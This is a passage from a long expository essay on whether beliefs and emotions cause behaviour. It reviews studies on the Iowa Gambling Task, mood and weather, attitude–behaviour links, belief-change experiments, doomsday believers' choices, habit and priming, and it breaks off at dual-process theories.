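Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, compared healthy players with patients who had damage to the prefrontal cortex, particularly its ventromedial part, which lies low near the middle of the forehead. Such patients have trouble making decisions in everyday life. The researchers measured players' skin conductance during the card game, because it rises when a person sweats slightly and is a sign of arousal. They stopped the game after the first 20 cards, and then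 after every ten, to ask the players what they knew and how they felt about it.

Healthy players began to choose better, and to show a stronger skin response when considering a card from a bad deck, before they could say which decks were bad. The patients never developed this response. They kept choosing from the bad decks, even those patients who had worked out which decks were bad. The researchers concluded that unconscious signals guide healthy people before knowledge does, and that knowledge without these signals may not be enough to choose well.

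The patients are the most important evidence on whether belief can guide choices without feeling. Some of them wanted to win and knew which decks would help. On the usual belief-desire account, that should have been enough to change their choices.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. A player with a tentative idea about the decks might not mention it when asked only what was going on in the game. So they asked 20 students the original questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, in which the students rated each deck, estimated its average payoff, and named the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one for the rest of the game. Because decks A and B pay well at first, Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it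 came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best so far.

At every pause, most of the students with the detailed questionnaire could identify one of their two best decks. They identified the better decks more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because some were still exploring or enjoyed taking risks. When they chose well, nearly all could give figures that justified the choice. One exception seemed to be choosing at random, and the only other clear one gave poor figures but had described the decks in words well enough to explain her choices. Maia and McClelland add that the 1997 evidence for good choices by players who still had no idea about the decks was not statistically significant.

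*Performance Under Stress* does not claim that the students' knowledge caused their choices. Someone might choose a deck for one reason and produce a good justification only when a researcher asks for it. The paper also raises the worry that the questions may have encouraged the students to reason. Both groups of students did about equally well, but this does not remove the worry, because both had to stop and answer questions.

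Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, pointed out that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured skin conductance and asked players about the decks after every ten cards. They found that players learned to choose well after gaining knowledge of the decks, but that no difference in skin conductance between good and bad choices preceded this learning.

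Even in the original game, the skin response may not have been a sign that a deck was bad, because the bad decks also had the most variable results. When researchers led by Tomb changed the game so that the good decks varied most, players had a stronger skin response before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them more often. Damasio's group replied that the response might reflect a good feeling in the new game and a bad one in the old. That is possible, but then players could not work out which deck to take from the skin response alone, and Maia and McClelland note that Damasio's group had not identified another bodily signal they could use.

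Another possible explanation for the patients' choices is that they had difficulty giving up a deck that had gone well. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss, which is $1,250. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and patients then did about as well as healthy players. In a simpler task, patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes could report that the rule for winning points had changed, but they kept following the old one. The patients are therefore good evidence that someone can know which option is better and fail to choose it, but much weaker evidence that a missing feeling is the cause.

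### Present and anticipated emotion

In *Does Emotion Cause Behavior (Apart from Making People Do Stupid, Destructive Things)?*, Baumeister, DeWall and colleagues describe a search through more than 4,000 articles in a leading journal of social psychology. The articles contained nearly 400 tests of whether an emotion explained the effect of something else. For example, if people become more aggressive after being rejected, researchers can test whether they do so because they are upset by the rejection. Only 17 per cent of the tests involving behaviour and 18 per cent of those involving judgements were statistically significant.

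The meta-analysis *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?* (DeWall and colleagues, 2016) reported that 22 per cent of tests of current emotion were significant. Researchers had rarely tested anticipated emotion, but 87 per cent of those tests were significant.

This large gap doesn't show that current emotions rarely affect behaviour. If they had no effect, only about 5 per cent of the tests of current emotion should have been significant. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and distress could affect behaviour in other ways even if it doesn't explain aggression after rejection. The two sets of tests may also have had different purposes. Many researchers probably tested current emotion to rule it out, whereas those who studied anticipated emotion were more likely to be hoping for an effect, and journals prefer to publish effects. *Credibility of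 results in emotion science* (2024) found evidence of such selection in emotion research, and predicted that between 15 and 70 per cent of replications would succeed.

In *Discrete Emotions Predict Changes in Cognition, Judgment, Experience, Behavior, and Physiology*, Lench, Flores and Bench (2011) combined the results of many experiments designed to produce emotions. As the title indicates, they found changes in behaviour as well as in judgement.

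Anticipated emotion predicts behaviour better than current emotion in at least one area, health. *Advantages of Anticipated Emotions over Anticipatory Emotions and Cognitions in Health Decisions* (Xu and Guo, 2019), a meta-analysis, found that behaviour had a correlation of 0.48 with anticipated emotion and 0.18 with emotions people already felt about a future outcome, such as worry. Anticipated emotion therefore statistically accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and current emotion for about 3 per cent. But a woman who expects to feel guilty if she misses a cancer screening probably also believes that screening works and that she ought to go. Those beliefs might lead her to go even if the expected guilt had no effect.

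### The pill that freezes moods

If sad people are more helpful than others, sadness may directly make them helpful, or they may help because they expect it to cheer them up. In 1984 Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini tested this by making some people sad and giving half of them a placebo described as a pill that would keep their mood the same for a while. Sadness made people more helpful only if they thought their mood could still change. Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips later found a similar result for anger, which did not make people more aggressive if they believed their mood could not change.

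Baumeister and his colleagues concluded that in such cases emotion is the result of behaviour, not its cause. Scarantino (2017), in *Do Emotions Cause Actions*, gives a convincing reply. People eat to reduce their hunger, but that doesn't make hunger an effect of eating. Similarly, relief from sadness may be an effect of helping, but the sadness came first and was part of what led the person to help. Sadness can cause helping even though sad people often help no one, because a cause need only make its effect more likely, as smoking does with cancer.

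Scarantino also doubts that a quick sense of good or bad could explain all the behavior that Baumeister attributes to it. An insult feels bad, yet it tends to make people attack rather than keep away. He thinks we need anger itself to explain this, because anger prepares a person for a particular kind of action and pushes other concerns aside.

Sadness has only a small effect on helping. *The relationship between sadness and prosocial behavior*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with about 10,000 participants, reports a correlation of 0.13. If the pill experiment is right, sad people have a reason to help that has little to do with the person in need, because they expect helping to make them feel better. Watching a comedy might improve their mood just as well.

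### Moods as information

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people treat their feelings as evidence. When a woman is asked whether her life is going well, she may just notice that she feels good and say yes, without reviewing her job, her marriage and her health. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall that the idea began when Schwarz noticed that his life looked better on some days than on others, though nothing important had changed.

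*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) reported two experiments testing whether people treat their mood as a sign of how their lives are going. In one, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail. In the other, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. Their average life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.57 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days, according to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015). When the interviewer began by asking about the weather, the difference largely disappeared. Schwarz and Clore proposed that people who had just been thinking about the rain blamed it for their mood, and so stopped treating the mood as a sign of how their lives were going.

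The difference between sunny and rainy days was remarkably large, with a *d* of about 1, which would put the average person on a sunny day above roughly 84 per cent of those on rainy days. Feddersen and his colleagues looked for the same effect in a survey that interviewed the same Australians repeatedly. It gave them some 96,000 answers from 11,000 people, according to Overcoming Bias' *Happy Weather*. They found some relation between the weather and satisfaction with life overall, but none with satisfaction with things such as jobs, homes or health. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, went further and concluded that the evidence was overwhelmingly against any effect of current weather on reported life satisfaction.

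An effect as large as the original one is no longer credible. The theory could still be true, as Data Colada accepts, because the weather may have too little effect on people's moods. The Australian pattern fits the theory to some extent, since people have better evidence than their mood about whether they like their jobs.

### Feelings that have nothing to do with the choice

An emotion is incidental to a choice if something unrelated to the choice produced it, as when a person places a bet after watching a sad film. Recent experiments suggest that such emotions have little effect on risk-taking. For *Incidental Emotions and Financial Risk-Taking* (2026), researchers showed people film clips and then measured how much financial risk they took. The clips strongly affected the emotions they were meant to produce, but people took about the same risks after positive clips, negative clips and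 no emotional clip.

The evidence from *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over* (Masters et al., 2025) is less clear. Emotions carried over into unrelated choices, especially when the odds were uncertain, but only men showed the effect. The emotions people reported also did not support some earlier claims about which emotions lead to which risks.

According to one theory, fearful people see more risk than angry people because fear involves uncertainty and a lack of control. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025) tested this on 780 participants by repeating three experiments from 2001. The results supported the theory for people's general optimism, but not for their risk preferences or their optimism about bad events. Chambers (2024) reviewed the work in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. Some of the emotions studied were lasting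 tendencies that participants already had, so they could be linked to optimism without causing it.

These findings are not evidence against felt reasons. When a film makes someone sad, the bet need not seem any worse to her, so there is no particular reason to expect her to bet differently. Fear of the bet itself, however, might make her refuse it, and might also be a response to a real drawback of the bet, such as a loss she could not afford.

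Experimenters can separate these possibilities by telling people where their feelings came from. If someone stops relying on a mood once she blames it on the rain, she had been treating it as evidence. If the mood still affects her as much as before, it is probably influencing her in some other way, as fear does when it keeps Fiona away from frogs she knows are harmless. A feeling is good evidence only if it varies with something that matters to the choice, and neither result shows that it does. The skin response in the card game may have met this condition, because it was stronger for decks with more variable results. A cautious player has some reason to avoid such decks, but in Tomb's version they were also the ones that made money, and most players sensibly chose from them.

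## How much does changing a belief change what people do?

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was common at the time, but only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to each place to ask whether it would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 92 per cent said no.

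The study became famous as evidence that attitudes have little to do with behaviour. An attitude, in this research, is an evaluation of something as good or bad, so it is closer to Davidson's pro attitude than to a belief. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, mention the objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who greeted the couple. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, say that readers have also misunderstood LaPiere, whose point was that a questionnaire may not measure how someone tends to act face to face with guests. A 2012 study of bed and breakfasts fits that reading. Owners more often declined or ignored an emailed honeymoon request from a man if his partner was also a man, but when researchers telephoned a different set of owners, all of them accepted.

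Studies that measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people also usually found only a weak link between them. In 1937 Corey recorded college students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes barely correlated with how much they cheated. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of such studies and concluded that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. He doubted that people have stable attitudes that guide both what they say and what they do.

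Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied that researchers had often tried to predict a single act from a general attitude. Someone who loves nature may still not recycle bottles this week, though over a year she will probably do more for the environment than someone who doesn't care about it. Her attitude to recycling is a better guide to whether she will recycle. Their review *Attitude-Behavior Relations* found strong links only when the attitude and the behaviour concerned the same action towards the same thing. *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, Kraus's meta-analysis of 88 studies, also found higher correlations when the measures of attitude and behaviour were equally specific, and when people were certain of their attitudes or had formed them through direct experience.

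Circumstances also affect how closely behaviour follows attitudes. In *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, a meta-analysis of about a thousand results, the average correlation between attitudes and behaviour was 0.41 when the difficulty of the behaviour and the social pressure were average. It fell to 0.30 when both were one standard deviation higher. A hotel clerk who disliked Chinese guests but did not want a scene in the lobby would be under this kind of social pressure.

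### The reasoned action model

Fishbein and Ajzen also proposed an account of how beliefs lead to behaviour, which they called the reasoned action approach. Suppose Nora is thinking of cycling to work. She believes that cycling would make her fitter and might make her arrive sweaty. Her attitude to cycling depends on how likely she thinks each outcome is and how good or bad she thinks it would be. In symbols,

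A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …,

where each *b* is the strength of a belief about an outcome and each *e* is her evaluation of that outcome. If she gives fitness a probability of 0.9 and a value of 2, and arriving sweaty a probability of 0.5 and a value of −3, her attitude is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. If she then learns that the office has a shower, and the second probability falls to 0.1, her attitude rises to 1.5.

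Her attitude then helps produce an intention, which is a decision or self-instruction to act. Her intention also depends on what other people do and expect, and on her confidence that she can manage the ride. The intention leads to the behaviour if nothing prevents it. On this model, the news about the shower can make Nora cycle only by changing her attitude and then her intention, and it may have little effect at either step.

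Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined six meta-analyses of studies that measured attitudes or intentions first and behaviour later.

| Measured first | Correlation with later behaviour | After controlling for past behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Intention | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The second column of figures matters more here because it controls for past behaviour. A man who already runs three times a week probably likes running, intends to run and will run next week, even if his attitude contributes nothing. Comparing people who have behaved alike so far removes much of this problem. Among them, attitudes account for about 2 per cent of the remaining variation in behaviour, and intentions for about 5 per cent.

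Conner and Norman call the 0.14 medium-sized, but they seem to use a threshold meant for a different statistic. By the usual standard for correlations, it is small. It may be an underestimate, though, because studies usually ask about past and later behaviour in the same way, which can make past behaviour look like a better predictor than it is. The 0.14 falls to 0.04 once intentions are taken into account, which supports the order of steps in the model.

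### Pleasant acts and useful acts

Researchers can ask people whether running is pleasant or whether it is healthy. Conner and Norman call the first an experiential attitude and the second an instrumental attitude. Considered separately, experiential attitudes have a correlation of 0.30 with behaviour, and instrumental attitudes 0.19. In a meta-analysis that entered both at once to measure how well each predicts behaviour independently of the other, the figures were 0.28 and 0.10. After controlling for past behaviour as well, they were 0.13 and 0.05, and the figure for instrumental attitudes was not statistically significant.

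How people expect an act to feel helps predict whether they will start doing more of it, while how useful they think it is hardly helps. Similarly, *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that people are more likely to carry out intentions based on feelings about the act than those based on thoughts about its consequences.

This is what we would expect if people act largely on felt reasons, but it is not strong evidence that they do. A correlation of 0.13 corresponds to less than 2 per cent of the variation. A rating of running as pleasant is also a belief about a feeling, like an anticipated emotion. Usefulness may matter more than it appears from the figures. Nearly everyone agrees that exercise is healthy, so this belief can't distinguish much between those who exercise and those who don't, even if it is the main reason many people exercise.

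Experiments give some further support. Carfora and colleagues sent people messages about either the experience of eating fruit and vegetables or its benefits. The messages about experience appeared to work as the reasoned action model predicts, by changing experiential attitudes, then intentions, and then what people ate. In a meta-analysis by Rhodes and colleagues, exercise programmes that did more to improve people's feelings about exercise also did more to increase how much they exercised.

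### When experimenters change people's minds

Hagger (2025), in *Psychological Determinants of Health Behavior*, points out that researchers often describe links between beliefs and behavior as causal when most of the evidence is correlational. To test whether a belief affects behavior, experimenters have to change the belief and see what people do.

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 randomised experiments that strengthened people's intentions. On average, intention changed by a *d* of 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated groups had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of people in the comparison groups, and did more of the intended behaviour than about 64 per cent of them.

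Some of that 0.36 may have come from something other than the change in intentions. Conner and Norman report that 15 other experiments barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07) but changed behaviour by 0.20. A programme that teaches people to cook might improve their diet without making them any more determined to eat well. Still, the experiments that changed intentions most also tended to change behaviour most, so intentions probably do have some effect.

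The difference between 0.66 and 0.36 reflects what psychologists call the intention–behaviour gap. Sheeran and Webb trace it mainly to "inclined abstainers", people who intend to act and then don't. Some forget. In one experiment, 8 per cent of healthy young people forgot to do something they had intended to do only five seconds earlier, and 24 per cent forgot when they had to divide their attention. Others fail to prepare, as when someone firmly intends to use a condom but never buys any. Feelings can also stop people from acting. Patients worried about a first therapy session were more likely to miss it, even if they strongly intended to go. And some people change their minds, which helps explain why stable intentions predict behaviour better than unstable ones, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.27 in one study.

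Experiments on attitudes give similar results. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (2016), a meta-analysis of 204 experimental tests by Sheeran and colleagues, found that changing people's attitudes changed their behaviour by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. The effect was 0.36 for changing what people thought others did or expected, and 0.47 for changing their confidence that they could carry out the behaviour.

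These results show what tends to happen when an experimenter succeeds in changing someone's mind. They exclude failed attempts, which are common. Experiments on attitudes in this analysis changed them by 0.47 on average, but a separate meta-analysis that did not select for success found an average change of only 0.24 across 70 programmes.

### Which interventions work best

In *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) ranked interventions by what they try to change, and measured their effects with odds ratios. The odds of an act are the number of people who do it divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio divides the odds with the intervention by the odds without it. The last column of the table shows what each average odds ratio would mean if half the people would have acted without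 the intervention.

| Target of the intervention | Average odds ratio | Share who would act, instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.11 | 53% |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | 59% |
| Emotions | 1.60 | 62% |
| Attitudes to the behaviour | 2.09 | 68% |
| Habits | 2.65 | 73% |
| Access | 4.89 | 83% |

Improving access includes opening vaccination sites near people's homes. Albarracín and colleagues call the effect of targeting beliefs negligible and advise policymakers to focus on removing obstacles.

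That advice seems sound, but the ranking is weaker evidence against the importance of beliefs than it looks. The average effect for beliefs was only 0.01 below the 1.44 cut-off for a small effect, and a health service would be glad of an effect that size, which would raise attendance from 50 to 59 per cent. The categories also overlap. Albarracín and colleagues count messages about the benefits of an act as attempts to change attitudes, but such messages work, if they work at all, by giving people beliefs about those benefits. Because the review sorted interventions by their aims, a low average may mean either that people's beliefs did not change or that their beliefs changed without affecting their behaviour.

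One case in the review separates these possibilities. Some programmes try to improve students' performance at school by convincing them that they can improve their abilities. The effect on performance was a *d* of 0.05 across all the experiments, and 0.04 in those that changed what the students believed. Changing the belief barely affected performance, perhaps because doing better at school takes much more than thinking it possible.

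The review's clearest result is that interventions achieve less than correlations would lead us to expect. Albarracín and colleagues suggest that people may adjust their stated attitudes to match what they already do. Someone who has always driven to work may decide that he likes driving, and changing his opinion will not make him take the bus.

### Donations before and after the evidence

Most of these experiments tried to change attitudes or intentions. Vlasceanu, McMahon and colleagues (2023), in *Political and Nonpolitical Belief Change Elicits Behavioral Change*, changed beliefs about matters of fact. In their first experiment, 183 people rated the accuracy of 16 statements about health, such as "A child's untreated wandering eye can lead to permanent vision loss." Half of the statements were true. Each of the 16 was matched with a campaign to raise awareness of the issue, and participants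 decided how to divide a $100 donation among the campaigns. The researchers then told them which statements were true, adding only that studies or reports supported or contradicted each one. Participants rated the statements again and could change their donations.

At the start, people gave more to campaigns whose statements they believed. After seeing the evidence, they changed their beliefs, and the more they came to believe a statement, the more money they moved to its campaign.

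Giving cost the participants nothing, because the researchers had promised to provide the money (and the campaigns were fictitious). The second experiment corrected this by letting 393 Americans keep any part of $10 that they didn't give away. It used eight political statements, four more popular with Democrats and four with Republicans. Changes in belief again predicted changes in donations, but when the researchers looked at the parties separately, they found this link only for Democrats on Democratic topics.

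Vlasceanu and colleagues treat this asymmetry with caution, since they had not planned the analysis. They collected the data in January 2021, days before a Democratic president took office, which may have affected Republicans' answers. The sample also included only 137 Republicans, compared with 256 Democrats, so a weak link among Republicans would have been harder to detect.

The ordinary belief-desire account explains part of the pattern more simply. One of the statements was that millions of American children had witnessed a shooting in the past year, and the matching campaign was for gun control. A Republican could accept the evidence and still not want to pay for such a campaign. Similarly, earlier studies found that supporters of Donald Trump who accepted corrections of his false statements were no less inclined to vote for him. Those statements may never have been the reason they supported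 him.

For the first experiment, the researchers also used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the evidence's effect on donations came through changes in belief. The estimate was 34 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 17 to 50 per cent. As they acknowledge, this analysis can't establish that the beliefs caused the donations. They controlled which evidence people saw but not how much each person's beliefs changed. Attentive participants might have changed both their ratings and their donations more than careless ones, which would link the two even if neither change caused the other. Participants may also have guessed that they were supposed to move their money to the true statements.

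### Five dollars before the end of the world

Harold Camping, who ran the American network Family Radio, predicted that on 21 May 2011 God would take the saved to heaven, and that everyone else would suffer for five months until he destroyed the earth. Some followers reportedly spent their savings or wound down their businesses. In the two weeks before the date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, tested whether Camping's followers really believed him.

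Researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in California and offered people a choice between $5 that day and a larger sum in four weeks, when, according to Camping, money would be worthless. Participants saw 50 amounts, from $1 to $500, and circled each one they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. If a participant won a coin toss, the researchers drew one of the amounts at random. Winners who had circled that amount received a cheque for it, which they couldn't cash for four weeks, and winners who hadn't received $5 at once. This gave participants a reason to answer honestly. For comparison, the researchers made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Judgment Day but do not claim to know when it will come.

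The typical Adventist was willing to give up $5 immediately for $7 later. Of the 23 Family Radio members, all but one preferred the immediate $5 to almost any later amount offered, and the other would wait only for at least $200.

These choices show how confident they were. If Family Radio members were as patient as the typical Adventist, they would have valued a guaranteed $7 in four weeks the same as $5 that day. To turn down nearly $500 in four weeks, they must have thought the chance of being able to use it was no more than about 7 in 500, so they were at least 98.6 per cent confident in the prophecy. In the questionnaire, most had said they were certain.

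The sample was small, and about half of those who read the consent form declined to take part. People had also chosen their own religious groups, so the two may have differed in ways besides this belief. But it is hard to think of another difference that would make people refuse to wait four weeks for a hundred times as much money. The Adventists' answers make it unlikely that religious people in general distrusted the researchers or misunderstood the task.

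Augenblick and colleagues varied the cost of the belief by giving the choice either a 6 or a 50 per cent chance of counting. This made no detectable difference. When 21 May passed uneventfully, followers on an online message board proposed one new date after another, usually within a day, until Camping announced on 23 May that the judgment had been spiritual.

### Why the averages are small

The Family Radio members only had to decide whether money would be any use in four weeks. Their belief settled that, and almost everyone would rather have money they can use. Most choices depend on much more than one belief. A woman who learns that cancer screening saves lives may not change what she does, because she already thought so or because she can't take the morning off work.

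A belief can also change a great deal without affecting a choice. In the umbrella case, Anna should take her umbrella whenever her credence in rain is above 0.1. A forecast that raises her credence from 0.3 to 0.8 won't change what she does, but one that raises it from 0.05 to 0.15 should. An experiment that gives the same forecast to a thousand people will find a small average effect on what they do if few of them were near the point where they would switch.

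Some beliefs matter so much that everyone has them. Drivers press the brake because they believe it will slow the car, and they would not press it otherwise. But since all drivers believe this, a study of them would find no correlation between the belief and braking.

Conner and Norman report that changing attitudes had less effect on things people do often, such as eating, than on things they do occasionally, such as getting screened for cancer, probably because everyday behavior is more habitual.

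Finally, the same belief can move people in opposite directions. If two friends hear that a party will be loud, one may decide to go and the other to stay at home. The average effect on attendance is then zero, even though the news changed what each of them did.

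## How much action happens without deliberation?

On most mornings Anna takes her umbrella without deliberating. If most action is like this, that would help explain why changing people's beliefs often has little effect on their behaviour. *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being* (Bargh and Chartrand, 1999) makes the stronger claim that features of people's surroundings trigger most of what they do each day, through mental processes they neither notice nor guide.

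Bargh and Chartrand based part of their case on experiments on self-control. In one, people who had to eat radishes and leave the chocolates alone gave up sooner on an unrelated puzzle. Baumeister and his colleagues inferred that conscious control draws on a small resource that soon runs out, and concluded that such control guides behaviour only about 5 per cent of the time. Bargh and Chartrand argued that automatic processes must guide the rest. But in 2016, 23 laboratories looked for the same kind of effect in more than 2,000 people and found almost none. Even if conscious control is rare, people's standing beliefs, like Anna's about umbrellas, may still guide most of what they do.

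### Four marks of an automatic process

*The four horsemen of automaticity* (Bargh, 1994) identifies four marks of an automatic process: the person is unaware of it, did not intend to start it, spends little or no effort on it, and cannot stop it. Few processes have all four. A skilled typist intends to type and can stop, but finding the keys takes her no effort. Someone who blinks at a puff of air knows that he has blinked, though he didn't intend to and couldn't have prevented it.

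Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, explains why the marks of an automatic process don't always occur together. She argues that they describe the conditions under which a process can run, such as whether the person has a certain goal or attention to spare, and that these conditions can vary separately. One condition can also compensate for another. A driver who misses a dim road sign at a glance might take it in if it were brighter or if she had longer to look. The same process of reading a sign can therefore be conscious on one occasion and unconscious on another.

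A single action can also be automatic in one respect and controlled in another, as *On Automaticity and Control* points out about mental processes in general. Anna may take her umbrella intentionally but use one hand rather than the other out of habit. So when a psychologist calls an action automatic, we need to ask in which respects. A person may intend an action, notice it and be able to stop it without having deliberated about it.

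### How a setting comes to prompt an action

A habit is a learned link through which a familiar setting prompts an action. McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?*, give the example of having a beer after getting home from work. Each repetition strengthens the link, until coming home is enough to prompt the urge for a beer. The cue can also be a sound, another person or the previous step in a routine. Rebar writes in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* that a habit takes around two months to form with daily repetition, although one study found a range of 4 to 335 days.

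With practice, a sequence of actions may come to work as a single unit. Once rats had learned a route through a maze, cells in their striatum responded mainly at its beginning and end. This would explain how someone can drive to work and remember little of the trip.

Habits can also persist when the action no longer gives people what they want. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and others gave cinemagoers popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of it if it was stale. Those who usually ate it there ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. When the researchers showed people videos in a meeting room instead, even those with the habit ate less stale popcorn than fresh.

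Some psychologists would say that the cinemagoers still had a goal, perhaps to keep their hands busy. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) point out that nobody could refute this, because one can always suppose some goal. Humeans face a similar objection when they suppose an earlier desire. Wood and her colleagues also reject the idea that behaviour must be either entirely directed by goals or entirely unaffected by them.

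### How much of daily life is habit?

For *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) texted 105 adults in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week. Each time, participants described what they were doing and rated how far they had started it without thinking, how automatically they were doing it, and whether it fitted a plan or goal. The 3,755 reports were most often of work or study, housework or childcare, and looking at screens.

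The participants had started 65 per cent of these actions out of habit, were carrying out 88 per cent habitually, and had intended 76 per cent. According to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), 46 per cent were both started by habit and intended. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Intended | Not intended |
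|---|---|---|
| Started by habit | 46% | 19% |
| Not started by habit | 30% | 5% |

People may well form habits that support their goals. The university takes the 46 per cent of actions that were both habitual and intended as a sign of this, but the figure is no evidence for it. If habit and intention were unrelated, we would expect 65 per cent of the intended actions to be habitual, which would be 49 per cent of all actions, and the real overlap is slightly smaller. People had intended about 71 per cent of the actions they started by habit, and about 86 per cent of the others.

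Habit and intention seldom conflicted. Only 19 per cent of the actions were habitual and unintended, and these probably include many that people had no plan about either way, such as scratching an ear.

The 88 per cent figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it includes any action that habit made easier, even in part. Silicon Canals, a news site, gives the example of a jogger on an unfamiliar route who watches for the next turning while her legs move automatically. People in the study started exercise out of habit more often than they did other activities, but they were less likely to carry it out habitually.

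Earlier diary studies produced lower figures. In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave students a watch that chimed every hour and asked them to record what they were doing, thinking and feeling. They counted an action as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35 per cent of the actions in a first study of 70 students and 43 per cent in a second study of 209.

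In the first study, the students' thoughts matched what they were doing only 40 per cent of the time during habits, compared with 70 per cent during other actions. The second study found a similar difference for driving and watching television alone, which some students did habitually and others did not. This suggests that the difference did not arise only because habits tend to be easy things, like brushing one's teeth. Habits also came with weaker emotions, as one would expect if people perform them with few felt reasons, although the difference was just 0.09 on a three-point scale.

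The two teams measured different things, so their results don't necessarily show that life has become more habitual since 2002. Wood and her colleagues measured repetition, so a student who agonised over an essay at the same desk every day had a habit by their test. Rebar and her colleagues measured whether an action felt automatic, so catching a falling cup could count as a habit even if the person had never done it before. Their figure of 65 per cent also depends on how automatic an action had to feel to count. McLaurin and colleagues, who used the same reports, found that the average rating for starting an action automatically was 4.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the middle.

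Both teams relied on people's own reports, which is a weakness in studies of what people do without awareness. McLaurin and colleagues reply that people can report the symptoms of a habit, such as having started something without thinking, even if they can't observe the process. This is reasonable, but a person who has just been interrupted may be guessing whether she thought about what she was doing. Text messages will also miss most very short actions, such as locking a door, so the true share of habitual actions could be higher. Together, the diary and text-message studies suggest that habit prompts between about a third and two-thirds of what people do, depending on what counts as a habit.

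### Priming

Habits need repetition, but some psychologists believed that a few words could prompt an action without any training. In an early experiment, people who had read words related to hostility then gave another person longer electric shocks. But the experimenters had told them to give shocks, so the words could only have affected how they carried out an instruction.

In 1996, Bargh, Chen and Burrows tested whether words could affect behaviour that nobody had asked for. They had 30 students make sentences out of jumbled words. For half of the students, the words included some associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle", but none about being slow. An assistant then secretly timed the students as they left down a corridor about ten metres long. Those who had seen the old-age words took 8.3 seconds on average, and the others took 7.3. A second group of 30 gave almost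 the same result.

In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 people, using infrared beams instead of a stopwatch. The words made no difference to how fast people walked. The researchers then ran it again with ten new experimenters, and led half of them to expect that the old-age words would slow people down. This time the words slowed people down, but only when the experimenter expected it. The experimenters had probably revealed what they expected through their behavior. If so, something the participants did not notice affected how they walked, but it was not the words alone.

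Reviews differ on how strong the evidence for priming is. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 351 studies, Dai, Albarracín and colleagues found an average effect on behaviour of *d* = 0.37. Publication bias, journals' preference for positive results, can inflate such an average, but the estimate changed little when the team applied statistical corrections for it.

Those methods can only estimate what is missing from the published record. Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues instead collected 70 close replications of priming studies and reported the results in 2024. Of the 18 replications whose team included an original author, 12 succeeded. None of the other 52 did, and their average effect was 0.002. The original researchers may know how to run these experiments properly, but an effect that only they can produce is not a good basis for claims about everyday life, so I would put more weight on the independent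 replications than on the meta-analysis.

A more modest kind of priming is well established. For example, people recognise the word "nurse" faster just after reading "doctor". But there is no good evidence that incidental words about old age or hostility much influence what people do, so Bargh and Chartrand's claim about everyday life has to rest mainly on habit.

### Two types of thinking

Dual-process theories divide thinking into two types. According to Evans and Stanovich (2013), Type 1 processes are fast and run by themselves once something triggers them. They supply a default response, which a person acts on unless Type 2 processes intervene. Type 2 processes let a person think through possibilities, and they use working memory, which holds a small amount of information in mind at once.

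The standard example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. Those who check find that the bat would then cost $1.10 by itself, and that the ball must cost 5 cents. On the traditional account, Type 1 thinking produces the wrong answer and Type 2 thinking corrects it.

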